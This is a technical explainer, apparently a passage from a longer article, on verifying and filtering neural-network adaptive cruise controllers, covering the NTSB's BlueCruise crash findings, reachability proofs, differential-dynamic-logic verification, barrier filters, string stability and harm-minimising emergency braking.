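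The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) covers two crashes that involved this problem, in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph (31 m/s) at night. The two crashes killed three people. The cars recorded no braking by either the drivers or the systems before impact.

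Ford's BlueCruise combines ACC with automatic steering that keeps the car in its lane. Ford designed the ACC not to slow down for detected stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving, when the car is travelling above 65 mph (29 m/s). Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because of false alarms and the danger of sudden braking in traffic. The owner's manual does not mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system without that speed limit, but it requires high confidence that the object is a hazard. Ford said it would not expect the current generation of such systems to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these.

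The Philadelphia car recorded what its sensors tracked in the last two seconds before impact. At the start of that period, the stationary car was 64 m ahead, but the system was tracking a moving vehicle 71 m ahead and to the right, probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. The stationary car first appears in the data 0.4 s before impact, about 15 m ahead.

Given the same information, a headway filter with τ = 1.8 s and γ = 0.5 would have required braking at only 1.7 m/s² for the tracked moving vehicle, at about 22 m/s. For the stationary car it would have required 15.8 m/s², which no ordinary car can deliver, so it would have braked fully. Immediate full braking could still have prevented the collision, because the Ford needed just over 51 m to stop at about 9.8 m/s². By the time the stationary car appeared in the data, the filter would have required 29 m/s², and no braking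 could have avoided the impact.

The crashes do not test barrier-filtered learning, because the NTSB does not mention a reinforcement-learning policy or a barrier constraint in its account of BlueCruise. Two investigations also cannot establish a crash rate. The NTSB found serious human causes in both crashes. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone, and travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB also listed the San Antonio system's failure to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, had three BlueCruise investigations pending when the journalist David Shepardson reported on the findings.

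From September 2029, a US standard will require better detection in most new light vehicles. Their automatic emergency braking must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph (28 m/s), including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate, and the standard does not specify how much speed the car must lose. In Europe, the safety-rating programme Euro NCAP tests ACC approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h. It also tests cut-outs that reveal another vehicle two or three seconds before a collision would occur, but the revealed vehicle is moving and the test car travels at no more than 90 km/h.

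A barrier can allow for undetected vehicles if the designer reverses the usual assumption and treats the road as blocked wherever the sensors have not confirmed that it is clear. The car must then be able to stop within the confirmed distance R, so its speed cannot exceed √(2bR). Braking at b = 5 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 90 m of confirmed clear road. If its sensors can reliably rule out a stationary vehicle only within 60 m, it must slow to 24.5 m/s, or 88 km/h. The NTSB's recommendation that maximum speeds for partial automation should reflect what the whole system can do follows the same logic. The guarantee then depends on how often the sensors wrongly report a clear road, which only testing can measure.

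## Can anything be proved about the neural network itself?

The barrier guarantee applies to a car with its filter switched on, whatever network proposes the commands. It does not imply that the network would be safe on its own or that it drives well. An untrained network that always proposes +2 m/s² is safe with a filter and dangerous without one, and it drives poorly in both cases. A network that always brakes fully never hits the vehicle ahead if it starts from a recoverable state, but it is unusable as cruise control.

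Mathematics can sometimes prove that an unfiltered network is safe, at least for a small network and a given vehicle model. One method covers every possible trajectory over a few seconds. Another checks that the network obeys a rule already proved safe for any length of time. Only driving tests can show whether the network drives well, because fuel use, comfort and following distance depend on the traffic.

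### Following all trajectories at once

Reachability analysis starts from a whole set of states, whereas a simulation follows one trajectory from a single state. The analysis first calculates an enclosure of the network's outputs, a range that is certain to contain every command the network could give in those states. It then applies the vehicle model to the states and commands to enclose the states the car could be in one time step later. The calculation repeats from there until the end of the chosen period.

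If none of the enclosures contains an unsafe state, every trajectory from the starting set is safe. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop* that an enclosure that overlaps the unsafe states does not show whether the car can reach an unsafe state. This is because an enclosure usually includes states that the car can never reach.

A network with a single ReLU unit is enough to show how this happens. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Let c be the closing speed in metres per second, and let the network command the acceleration

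a = −max(0, c − 8)

The car brakes only when it is closing at more than 8 m/s. Suppose the lead vehicle holds 20 m/s, the gap is 60 m and the ego vehicle travels at 26 to 30 m/s, so the closing speed c is between 6 and 10 m/s. The running example is the upper end of this range. Suppose also that the network gives one command per second, which keeps the arithmetic short. After each step, the new closing speed is c + a and the gap has shrunk by c metres.

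The ReLU's input, c − 8, lies between −2 and 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2 and the command a lies between −2 and 0 m/s². Adding the ranges of c and a puts the new closing speed between 6 − 2 = 4 and 10 − 0 = 10 m/s. The true range is only 6 to 8 m/s, because a car closing at 8 m/s or less keeps its speed and a faster one slows to a closing speed of 8 m/s. The calculated range is too wide because the calculation combines the fastest car with the weakest braking, although this network brakes hardest for the fastest car.

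The error grows with time. The upper end of the range stays at 10 m/s in every step, so after six seconds the enclosure includes a gap of 60 − 6 × 10 = 0, a collision. In the model, the shortest gap any of these cars can have at that moment is 10 m.

Better tools preserve the connection between the speed and the command. For an input z between −2 and 2, the ReLU's output y lies between two straight lines:

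z ≤ y ≤ (z + 2)/2

With z = c − 8, the new closing speed c − y is at most c − (c − 8) = 8 and at least c − (c − 6)/2 = c/2 + 3, which is never below 6. For this one step, the lines give the exact range, 6 to 8. In a network with many units, the gaps between the lines accumulate across layers and steps.

A tool can then split the problem into closing speeds below and above 8 m/s. The ReLU is a straight line in each part, so it needs no approximation. But the number of cases can double with every split. Most of the research in this field concerns where to split and how to avoid splitting too often.

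### The cruise-control benchmark

Developers of these tools compare them in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition in formal verification with a category for neural-network controllers. ACC was one of that category's original problems and had appeared in every edition as of *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022). The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) covers the newest edition. Akinwande and colleagues used the previous year's problems, from the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), and ran the tools themselves, so their results are not official competition results.

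The model tracks the position, speed and acceleration of both vehicles. The network has five layers of 20 ReLU units. It receives the set speed of 30 m/s, a desired headway of 1.4 s, the ego speed, the gap and the relative speed. At the start, the gap is between 79 and 100 m, the lead vehicle travels at 32 to 32.2 m/s and the ego vehicle at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The lead vehicle then brakes with a commanded deceleration of 2 m/s², which takes effect with a short lag. For five seconds, the gap must stay at or above

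10 m + 1.4 s × v_f

This is a headway rule with a standstill distance, and it requires 52 m at 30 m/s.

Akinwande and colleagues introduced CLIPPER, a tool that encloses the network and the vehicle model together and processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. They compared it with five existing tools, all using time steps of 0.1 s.

| Tool | Time to prove the ACC property |
|---|---|
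| CLIPPER | 0.5 s |
| immrax | 10.0 s |
| OvertPoly | 12.0 s |
| CORA | 60.4 s |
| OVERTVerify | 111.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | no proof |

Five tools proved that the network satisfies the property. CROWN-Reach failed, but it found no counterexample, so its failure is not evidence against the network. The ranking is less certain than the proofs because CLIPPER's developers produced it. They had to modify CROWN-Reach to work in time steps, and they ran CORA with a less precise setting because it crashed with its usual one.

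The vehicle models were harder to enclose than the networks. In all 12 problems in the suite, splitting the range of a vehicle's state always helped CLIPPER more than splitting a ReLU's input, so it never split a ReLU's input. None of the tools could prove the required property for a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables.

The ACC property is easy for the network to satisfy. In the worst starting state, the gap is 79 m, the lead vehicle is travelling at 32 m/s and the ego vehicle at 30.2 m/s. Over five seconds, the lead vehicle slows to about 23 m/s and covers just under 140 m. If the ego vehicle held its speed, it would cover 151 m and the gap would still be about 67 m, some 15 m more than the rule requires. A network could therefore pass without ever braking, so the proof mainly shows that this one does not speed up much.

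### What a five-second proof leaves out

The car that never brakes would break the rule less than two seconds after the benchmark ends. Similarly, a tool with tight enclosures could correctly prove that the network with one ReLU avoids a collision for six seconds. But the car keeps closing on the lead vehicle at up to 8 m/s, and the one that started at 10 m/s hits it after about 7.3 s.

A proof that covers a short period can sometimes be extended indefinitely. If every state the car can reach after five seconds lies inside the starting set, the same proof applies to the next five seconds, and so on. This method fails on the ACC benchmark, because the lead vehicle starts at 32 m/s or more and ends at about 23 m/s, which is outside the starting set.

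The proof also covers only the starting set, here a long gap and two nearly equal speeds. The running example, with a gap of 60 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, lies outside this set, as does any cut-in that leaves less than 79 m. The model does not cover a lead vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². Engineers can enlarge the starting set and allow harder braking, but the enclosures then become wider and the tool has to divide the problem more often.

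Another limitation is that Akinwande and colleagues' proof applies to an approximation that updates the vehicles' motion every 0.1 s, while the competition defines that motion in continuous time. They warn that results for one version do not automatically carry over to the other.

### Turning a proof about the car into a test of the network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids the time limit by analyzing the car separately from the network. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a proof about the car that does not involve a network. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine decisions made at separate moments with continuous motion, such as a computer that chooses an acceleration every tenth of a second while the car keeps moving.

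The proof concerns a control envelope, which is a rule that permits a range of commands in each state without choosing among them. In the ACC example, the lead vehicle travels at constant speed. The envelope applies to states in which the ego vehicle can still match that speed by braking at its limit b:

D > 0 and D ≥ c²/(2b)

Full braking is always an option. The envelope permits any other acceleration a if the car will still have enough room to brake at the next decision, T seconds later:

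D − cT − aT²/2 > (c + aT)²/(2b)

The left side is the gap at the next decision, and the right side is the distance the car will then need to brake. A further condition covers the case where the vehicles reach equal speed between two decisions. With b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, a car closing at 10 m/s may accelerate at 1 m/s² if the gap is more than about 11.2 m.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks that a car obeying the envelope never collides, however long it drives. ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula for checking whether a command is allowed in a given state. The remaining question is whether the network ever issues a command that violates the formula in a state that satisfies the braking condition.

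If the network gives an allowed command in every state where the car has enough room to brake, the network is safe for an unlimited time. The car starts with enough room, and each allowed command leaves it with enough room at the next decision, where the same reasoning applies. The network's verifier doesn't have to simulate the car, because the logical proof already covers its motion.

The network with one ReLU fails this test. Suppose the car is closing at 8 m/s with a gap of 10 m. It can still avoid a collision, because braking at 5 m/s² would take 6.4 m. But the network outputs zero, and one second later only 2 m are left. A verifier would report this state as a counterexample. The car that started at 10 m/s reaches the same state after six seconds, so a six-second proof would end just before the collision.

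The formula is hard to check because it contains squares, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' program, N³V, first encloses the curves between straight lines, then checks each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. For ReLU networks, this method is complete, meaning that given enough time it either proves the property or finds a real counterexample.

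### What the method found in learned cruise controllers

Teuber and colleagues trained two ACC networks with reinforcement learning, one with two layers of 64 ReLU units and one with four such layers. They checked gaps of up to 100 m and relative speeds of up to 200 m/s in either direction. The larger network gave an unsafe command for about 3% of its inputs. In one simulated run, it gave a wrong command at a gap of about 5 m and a closing speed of about 25 m/s, and the car crashed.

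N³V lists all the unsafe regions, which shows where the network needs more training. Teuber and colleagues retrained the larger network, starting about 13% of the runs inside those regions, and repeated the procedure once. N³V then proved the new network's commands safe except when the gap is less than 8 cm and the vehicles are closing at up to 2 m/s or separating at up to 0.1 m/s. For those states, they propose an emergency-braking controller, so the complete guarantee still depends on a rule that runs in the car, although it would very rarely be needed.

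The analyses took between 47 s and 300 s. The team also tested four reachability tools on 0.009% of the states that N³V had covered. One took almost 12 minutes to prove safety for 0.1 s, and the other three reached no conclusion. These tools had to compute the car's motion themselves, while N³V could rely on a finished proof, so the results don't show that the tools are badly designed.

That proof is only as realistic as its model, and the ACC model lets the car brake much harder than a real car can. Teuber and colleagues set the braking limit to 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. At this limit, a car closing at 10 m/s needs only half a metre to match the lead vehicle's speed, whereas at 5 m/s² it needs 10 m. The run that crashed began from a state in which no real car could have avoided the collision, since slowing by 25 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 62.5 m.

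The assumption that the lead vehicle holds a constant speed matters even more. In the running example, the envelope with b = 5 m/s² would allow the ego vehicle to accelerate at a gap of 60 m, although it needs 65 m if the lead driver makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s². "Infinite-time safety" in this example therefore means safety on an arbitrarily long trip behind a vehicle that never changes speed. The method does not require a constant lead speed. Engineers could start from an envelope based on both vehicles' stopping distances, but the verifier would then have to cover the lead vehicle's speed as another input.

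The team also applied VerSAILLE to a simulated airship that has to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. The trained network flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, yet the verifier found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the state space. The crash-free test didn't reveal this problem because the dangerous sequences of gusts were very rare in random wind.

### From run-time monitors to proofs about weights

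Fulton and Platzer had already combined differential dynamic logic with reinforcement learning in Justified Speculative Control, which Teuber and colleagues describe as closely related to their own method. Justified Speculative Control treats the learned policy as a black box and enforces the proven rule at run time, so it is in effect a filter whose constraint comes from a logical proof instead of a barrier function. VerSAILLE takes the same kind of rule and checks before the drive whether the network would ever break it.

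A barrier function could also supply the rule for the verifier to check. For the headway barrier, the verifier would search for a state with h ≥ 0 in which the network's command exceeds (v_l − v_f + γh)/τ. If no such state exists, the filter never has to act, and the car would be equally safe without it. But the barrier must not require harder braking than the braking limit allows, or no network that stays within that limit could pass.

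### Networks that cannot break the constraint

Designers can build a rule into a neural network instead of proving that the finished network obeys it. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a final layer that checks the network's raw output against a barrier constraint and the actuator limits. If the output satisfies them, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer calculates several corrected commands, each on the boundary of one or more constraints, and picks the closest one that satisfies all of them. The network is trained with this layer in place.

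The method also learns how quickly the car may approach the boundary. In the headway filter, the designer sets this rate, γ, to a fixed value. Zhao and colleagues replace that value with the output of a second network, which depends on the state. Changing the rate does not affect the safe set, because γh is zero at the boundary whatever γ is.

The guarantee is that a system starting in the safe set stays there. It requires a valid barrier function, an accurate model and at least one allowed command in every state. The learned rate, γ, can affect whether an allowed command exists. In the running example, γ = 0.5 per second requires braking at 3.9 m/s², but γ = 0.1 per second requires 5.2 m/s², which would leave a car that can brake at only 5 m/s² with no allowed command.

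Zhao and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, on a point robot moving among three obstacles and on a fixed-wing aircraft that had to stay out of restricted airspace. The table shows their results for the robot, where cost is how far the commands differ from those of a simple controller that heads straight for the goal. The quadratic program uses the better of two fixed rates.

| Controller | Constraint violations | Cost | Computing time for the test |
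|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with penalties | 2.7% | 19 million | 0.4 s |
| Quadratic program | none | 379 | 13.6 s |
| Safe-by-design network | none | 226 | 11.3 s |

The safe-by-design network avoids solving a quadratic program, but this saved only about 17% of the computing time, and the network still took more than 25 times as long as the ordinary one. Each round of training also took about six times as long. The network's lower cost is more useful than the time saved, although the cost varied considerably between the five training runs.

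For ACC, which has a single acceleration command, the final layer would do almost exactly what the headway filter does. The learned rate might smooth the car's response to slower traffic, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it on one car following another.

### A learned escape manoeuvre

For a system with many state variables, calculating all the recoverable states in advance takes too long. To find a valid barrier function without doing so, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small set of states in which a simple controller is provably safe, such as those of a drone hovering close to its target position. They then train a backup policy to bring the system into that set quickly without passing through an unsafe state.

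While the system runs, the computer simulates the backup policy from the current state. If the simulated path stays safe and reaches the small set in time, the current state is recoverable. A second policy, trained for performance, may then choose any command that keeps the state recoverable. A projection layer enforces this by replacing each unsafe command with the nearest allowed one.

The safety guarantee doesn't require any proof about the backup policy's neural network. If the network is poorly trained, more of its simulated escapes fail and the system may operate in fewer states, which reduces performance, but the states that pass the check are still recoverable.

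Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated unicycle that had to stay in a lane and on a quadrotor with ten state variables. They report that it was safe in every run and performed better than every method they compared it with. The guarantee requires a known, deterministic model, a starting state from which the backup policy can escape, and frequent enough updates. The method also requires two stages of training, and at every step it has to simulate an escape and solve an optimisation problem.

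Xu and colleagues' roundabout filter used the same idea with a fixed escape manoeuvre, full braking to a standstill. A learned manoeuvre adds little for ACC, because full braking is already the best response to the vehicle ahead. Because the model is deterministic, the simulation would also have to assume how the lead vehicle behaves, and the guarantee would hold only if the assumed behaviour were at least as bad as what the driver actually does.

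### Proof before the drive or a check during it

An offline proof applies to one set of weights, so any retraining voids it, even if the new network behaves almost identically. For a network as small as those in the ACC study, repeating the analysis takes only minutes, so engineers could do it after every training run, but not after every update during training, when the weights may change thousands of times. A filter also covers the training period.

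Network size is a more serious obstacle. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 ReLU units, which they describe as close to the limit for proofs that cover a network's entire input range. A filter works equally well with a network of any size, including one that processes camera images, as long as the filter receives the gap and the speeds separately.

A verified network can run without online optimisation, but for ACC this saves almost nothing, because the headway filter needs no solver.

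The better reason to verify a cruise controller is that the analysis finds unsafe commands before anyone drives the car. A filter would correct the same commands one at a time on the road, often by braking abruptly, and the designer would learn about them only from the records. In the ACC study, the counterexamples led directly to a better network. A designer could improve the network this way and still leave the filter on, so the car would stay safe even if a later software update made the network worse.

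Neither method protects against a wrong vehicle model, but a filter is easier to update when the model changes. If the road becomes slippery and the car detects it, the filter can use a lower braking limit from the next step. A proof about a network with fixed weights holds only for the braking limits covered by the analysis. Engineers would have to prove in advance that the network is safe at the lowest limit they expect, or make the limit one of the network's inputs and verify the network over the whole range of limits.

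## Does a safe gap ahead protect the vehicles behind?

A front-gap barrier constrains only the gap between the ego vehicle and the one ahead. It only caps the ego vehicle's acceleration, so it never prevents the car from braking harder than necessary. The calculation leaves out the vehicle behind, although that vehicle's driver needs time to react and its braking is limited too.

### A manoeuvre that is safe only at the front

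In the running example, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, 60 m behind a vehicle that holds 20 m/s. Suppose a van follows the ego vehicle at 30 m/s, 12 m behind. Its driver takes 1.5 s to react and can then brake at up to 5 m/s². The ego vehicle has to slow to 20 m/s, and the table compares two ways of doing so. Both satisfy the headway barrier throughout, with τ = 1.8 s and γ = 1 per second.

| Ego braking | Final gap ahead | Gap the van needs | Outcome behind |
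|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 43 m | 8.3 m | the van keeps 3.7 m |
| 5 m/s² | 50 m | 15 m | the van hits the ego vehicle at about 5.5 m/s |

At 20 m/s, the barrier requires a gap of 36 m. The harder braking therefore adds 7 m of unneeded gap ahead and causes a crash at the back. The van driver, following at a headway of 0.4 s, deserves most of the blame, but the ego vehicle could have prevented the collision.

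### Disturbances that grow along a line

Even without a crash, a small dip in speed can grow into a stop-and-go wave if each driver slows slightly more than the driver ahead. The CIRCLES test in Nashville was meant to reduce such waves. A line of vehicles is string stable if speed disturbances shrink as they pass from one vehicle to the next. Engineers usually check this for small, regular oscillations, whose amplitude must fall at every frequency. Yu, Zhao and Molnar (2023), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles*, use a weaker condition, head-to-tail string stability, which compares only the first and last vehicles.

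A car can avoid collisions without being string stable. Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023), in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control*, study a controller of the form

a = A(κ(D − D₀) − v_f) + B(v_l − v_f)

D₀ is the standstill distance, κ sets how fast the desired speed rises with the gap, and A and B are the strengths of the two responses. The controller is string stable if A ≥ 2(κ − B). One of their settings has κ = 0.6, A = 0.4 and B = 0.3 per second, which fails this condition because A would have to be at least 0.6. That setting also broke the headway limit in a simulated emergency stop, and a barrier filter corrected this.

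However, the filter does not give the car string stability. In steady driving below the speed limit, the controller keeps about 4 m more than the barrier requires, so a small disturbance never triggers the filter. According to the controller's equations, an oscillation with a period of about 32 s grows by 1.3% per car and almost doubles over 50 identical cars.

String stability doesn't prevent collisions either. Yu and colleagues simulated an automated car with a string-stable controller behind a vehicle that braked at 6 m/s² for 3.3 s. To keep the traffic behind it smooth, the car slowed much less than the vehicle ahead and hit it. With a barrier filter, the car avoided the collision, and the last car in the line still slowed less than the first. When the team limited every vehicle's braking to 7 m/s², the car hit the vehicle ahead again, but a longer time setting in the barrier prevented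 this. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) also warns that a platoon, a line of vehicles travelling together, can damp small disturbances and still be unsafe in hard braking.

A filter that intervenes late can make disturbances grow. Suppose the lead vehicle slows from 25 to 20 m/s and the ego vehicle matches it, but slow brakes have left the gap 3 m too short. The filter then requires further braking to restore the gap, even though the speeds match. With γ = 0.5 per second, it requires 0.8 m/s² at first, and the ego vehicle's speed dips 0.6 m/s below the lead vehicle's. With γ = 5, it requires 8.3 m/s², and the dip is 1.3 m/s even if the brakes deliver this at once. The next vehicle then faces a slowdown of 6.3 m/s instead of the original 5 m/s. If every car in the line overreacted in the same proportion, the fourth car behind the leader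 would slow by more than 12 m/s.

Designers can build controllers that both avoid collisions and maintain string stability. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves this for one conventional design. In *String stability and guaranteed safety via funnel cruise control for vehicle platoons* (2024), twenty simulated vehicles kept their prescribed distances when the leader braked fully at 5 m/s². Both results assume that every vehicle in the platoon uses the controller, so they do not cover platoons that include human drivers.

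### Constraints for the drivers behind

An automated car can influence the human drivers behind it only by changing its own speed. Its acceleration affects the first follower's acceleration after that driver responds, and the second follower's later still, so headway barriers for followers further back have a higher relative degree.

Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing margins. Let h₀ = D − τv_f be the automated car's own margin and h₁ = D₁ − τv₁ the first follower's, where D₁ is the gap behind the automated car and v₁ the follower's speed. Their method requires h₀ ≥ 0 and h₁ − h₀ ≥ 0, which together imply h₁ ≥ 0. The automated car's acceleration appears in the first derivative of h₁ − h₀, and the resulting constraint is a lower limit:

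a ≥ [(v_l − v_f) − (v_f − v₁) + τa₁ − k(h₁ − h₀)] / τ

Here a₁ is the follower's predicted acceleration, and k is the rate at which the difference may shrink. This constraint limits how hard the car may brake, while the front constraint sets the minimum braking required.

The comparison between front and rear margins is stricter than necessary. Suppose all vehicles are traveling at 15 m/s with τ = 0.3 s, and the automated car has 50 m ahead of it and a follower 20 m behind. The follower's headway is a comfortable 1.3 s, but the constraint classifies the state as unsafe because the front margin is 30 m larger than the rear one. It then pushes the automated car to speed up and close some of the gap ahead.

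### A learned controller in mixed traffic

In *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Yan and Yang (2024) apply these constraints to a neural network. They simulate five vehicles in one lane. Only the third is automated, and it receives the positions and speeds of the others by radio. They train the network with PPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy. The reward penalises speed differences along the line, headways of 2.5 s or more, and times to collision below 4 s.

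A quadratic program then corrects the network's command. The front headway of 0.3 s is a hard constraint, while the constraints for the followers have slack variables. A further constraint keeps the program solvable within the braking limit b:

a ≤ a_l + k_f(τb − (v_f − v_l))

This keeps the closing speed below τb, the most the brakes can handle at the edge of the headway barrier. With b = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.3 s, that is only 1.5 m/s. The car needs an estimate of the lead vehicle's acceleration a_l to apply this limit. If the lead vehicle brakes harder than b, the limit can still require more braking than the car can deliver.

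The constraints also require predicting how each human driver will respond. Zhou and colleagues combine a linear formula, based on the driver's gap and speed and the speed of the vehicle ahead, with a small neural network that corrects the formula's errors. They learn the formula's three coefficients from observed driving. For one simulated driver, the mean squared error in predicted acceleration was 0.0019, compared with 0.0024 for a standard estimation method.

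Training passes gradients through the quadratic program and adjusts the rates k along with the network. This partly solves the problem of a single acceleration limit blocking the learning signal. When the front limit is active, changing k still moves it, so training can make the filter act earlier or later. When only a follower's constraint is active, its slack lets most of the signal reach the network.

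### What happened in the tests

In training, the first vehicle's speed varied randomly from step to step. The tests used emergencies absent from training. In one, a vehicle ahead braked at 4 m/s² for 2.5 s. In the others, a driver behind the automated car accelerated at 1 m/s² for 4 s and held the higher speed for another 4 s, as a tired or distracted driver might. All the vehicles started at 15 m/s with gaps of 20 m, so if the automated car had held its speed while the first follower accelerated, the follower would have hit it after 7 s.

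| Controller | Vehicle ahead brakes | First follower accelerates | Second follower accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional car-following formula | no collision | collision | collision |
| Network without filter | collision | collision | collision |
| Network with filter, no learned driver model | – | no collision | collision |
| Network with filter and learned driver model | no collision | no collision | no collision |

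The last column shows the value of predicting drivers well. The automated car can make room for the second follower only if the first follower moves up behind it, so it has to predict how that driver will respond.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how hard and how long the other vehicles braked or accelerated. The filter increased the range of safe combinations by almost 60% when a vehicle ahead braked. It also let a follower accelerate for an average of 0.8 s longer before the situation became unsafe, and training converged faster. These gains are useful, but the conventional formula also avoided the collision in the braking test, so the comparison with an unfiltered network makes that test look harder than it was.

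### How much the followers' constraint guarantees

The paper's abstract claims a "system-level safety guarantee", but its discussion of the results describes the followers' safety as enhanced, not guaranteed. One reason safety isn't guaranteed is the slack in the constraints. The program minimises the squared correction plus the squared slack, with equal weights. With τ = 0.3 s and one follower's constraint active, slack absorbs 1/(1 + 0.3²) = 92% of any shortfall, and the car's acceleration makes up only 8%. With the slack weight of 100 and τ of 1 s that Yu and colleagues use, slack would absorb about 1% for the same kind of constraint. A heavier weight protects the follower better but makes the automated car react more strongly to vehicles behind it.

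The driver model is a bigger weakness, because Zhou and colleagues neither bound its error nor add a margin for it. Their simulated drivers respond immediately, according to a fixed formula, except during the programmed mistakes. If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s² and a real driver takes 1.5 s to react, the gap shrinks by 4.5 m before the driver does anything, whereas a model without a reaction time predicts braking almost at once. The error is largest in an emergency, when the prediction matters most. Zhao, Molnar and Yu (2024), in *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety*, represent unpredicted behaviour as an added disturbance and test their filters against it. This is more realistic but still requires some idea of how large the disturbance can be.

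No constraint on the automated car can stop the driver behind from accelerating, and the car can move forward only until it runs out of room ahead. The guarantee of a safe gap ahead is much stronger than any guarantee about the gap behind, because it depends on the car's own brakes and on measurements of one vehicle, and does not require the driver behind to behave as predicted.

### Three vehicles in an emergency stop

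In *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025), the controller minimises the harm to everyone involved and gives the front gap no priority. The first of three heavy vehicles brakes as hard as it can and warns the others by radio. The last vehicle brakes fully after 0.8 s. The middle vehicle can start braking after 0.5 s, and from then on a neural network chooses its acceleration.

The harm to each vehicle in a collision is the squared closing speed multiplied by the other vehicle's share of their combined mass. The two shares add up to one, so the total harm of an impact is the squared closing speed. The objective sums this over all impacts and adds a penalty for jerk. The training reward also penalises short gaps and short times to collision, and gives a bonus for stopping without a crash.

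Wang and colleagues compared the network with two baselines. In the first, which they call non-ethical, the middle vehicle brakes fully. In the second, it calculates the constant deceleration that minimises total harm. Their hybrid method predicts the harm from the network's plan and uses the plan only if that harm is no greater than under the best constant deceleration. The table covers 10,000 random cases with speeds of 18 to 22 m/s and gaps of 5 to 10 m. SAC is a learning algorithm that encourages the agent to keep trying varied actions.

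| Braking by the middle vehicle | Cases with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Hybrid, network trained with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Hybrid, network trained with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

These collision rates have little relevance to ordinary ACC because the headways are at most about 0.6 s. If all three vehicles start at 20 m/s, the last one travels 16 m before it begins to brake, and its brakes are no stronger than the first one's. Unless the two gaps total at least 16 m, there must be a collision, whatever the middle vehicle does. The gaps in the tests totaled between 10 and 20 m.

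A separate test with a half-trained network shows why the comparison step matters. Used alone, the network led to collisions in fewer cases than the constant-deceleration method (74.7% against 85.3%) but caused more harm on average (12.2 against 9.9), because some of the crashes were severe. The hybrid improved on both methods, with collisions in 59.9% of cases and an average harm of 7.4. Its safety bound holds only for predicted harm, and the prediction assumes that the radio messages are correct and the last vehicle brakes exactly as expected.

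### Sharing out too little room

Full braking did badly because the middle vehicle had stronger brakes than the last one (7 against 6 m/s²) and started braking 0.3 s earlier. Suppose all three vehicles travel at 20 m/s with gaps of 7 m. If the middle vehicle brakes fully, it has room to stop 1.8 m behind the first, but the last vehicle hits it at a relative speed of 4.2 m/s while both are still moving. If it brakes at 6.7 m/s² instead, it uses some of the spare space in front but still has enough room, and the impact speed falls to about 3.7 m/s, which reduces the harm by about a quarter.

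Reducing total harm further can mean accepting a collision at the front. The study's measure squares impact speed, so one impact at 4 m/s has a harm of 16, while two impacts at 2.5 m/s have a total of 12.5. The second outcome is better by this measure, but the people in the first vehicle would otherwise not have been hit. Favouring several mild impacts over one severe impact is reasonable for injuries, but it leaves open whether a car may involve a bystander to spare someone else.

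In one case, the PPO network accelerated before braking fully. The vehicle ahead was 5 m away and 4 m/s faster, so the car briefly had some room to move away from the vehicle behind. A front headway filter with τ = 1.8 s and γ = 1 would have prevented this acceleration. It requires a gap of 32 m at 18 m/s, so it would have forced full braking, the same response as the non-ethical baseline.

Front and rear constraints conflict when the lower limit on acceleration is above the upper limit. The ego vehicle cannot create more room once an emergency has begun. It can only divide what there is. If it has a gap D in front and a gap G behind, a stop without a collision requires at least

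D + G ≥ v_r t_r + v_r²/(2b_r) − v_l²/(2b_l)

where v_r, t_r and b_r are the following driver's speed, reaction time and braking limit. For the van in the first example, and a lead vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s², the two gaps must add up to 110 m. With the van 12 m behind, the ego vehicle needs 98 m in front, although it needs only 65 m for its own stop at 5 m/s². Even then, it would have to show its brake lights immediately and wait about a second before braking hard.

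Yu and colleagues give the front gap priority for four reasons. The car is primarily responsible for its own safety, a crash at its front would also endanger the vehicles behind, and human followers may not drive as the model predicts. Finally, if h₀ is negative, h₁ − h₀ ≥ 0 no longer implies that the follower is safe. But in their simulations, when the front rule was very cautious (the largest value of τ they tested), less acceleration by the last follower was enough to cause a collision.

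Minimising total harm makes better use of the available room when the predictions are right, as the three-vehicle results show. It also makes a front collision depend on another driver's reaction time. If the van driver reacts sooner than expected, the ego vehicle gains nothing by braking more gently, and it may hit the lead vehicle if it used up its front margin to do so.

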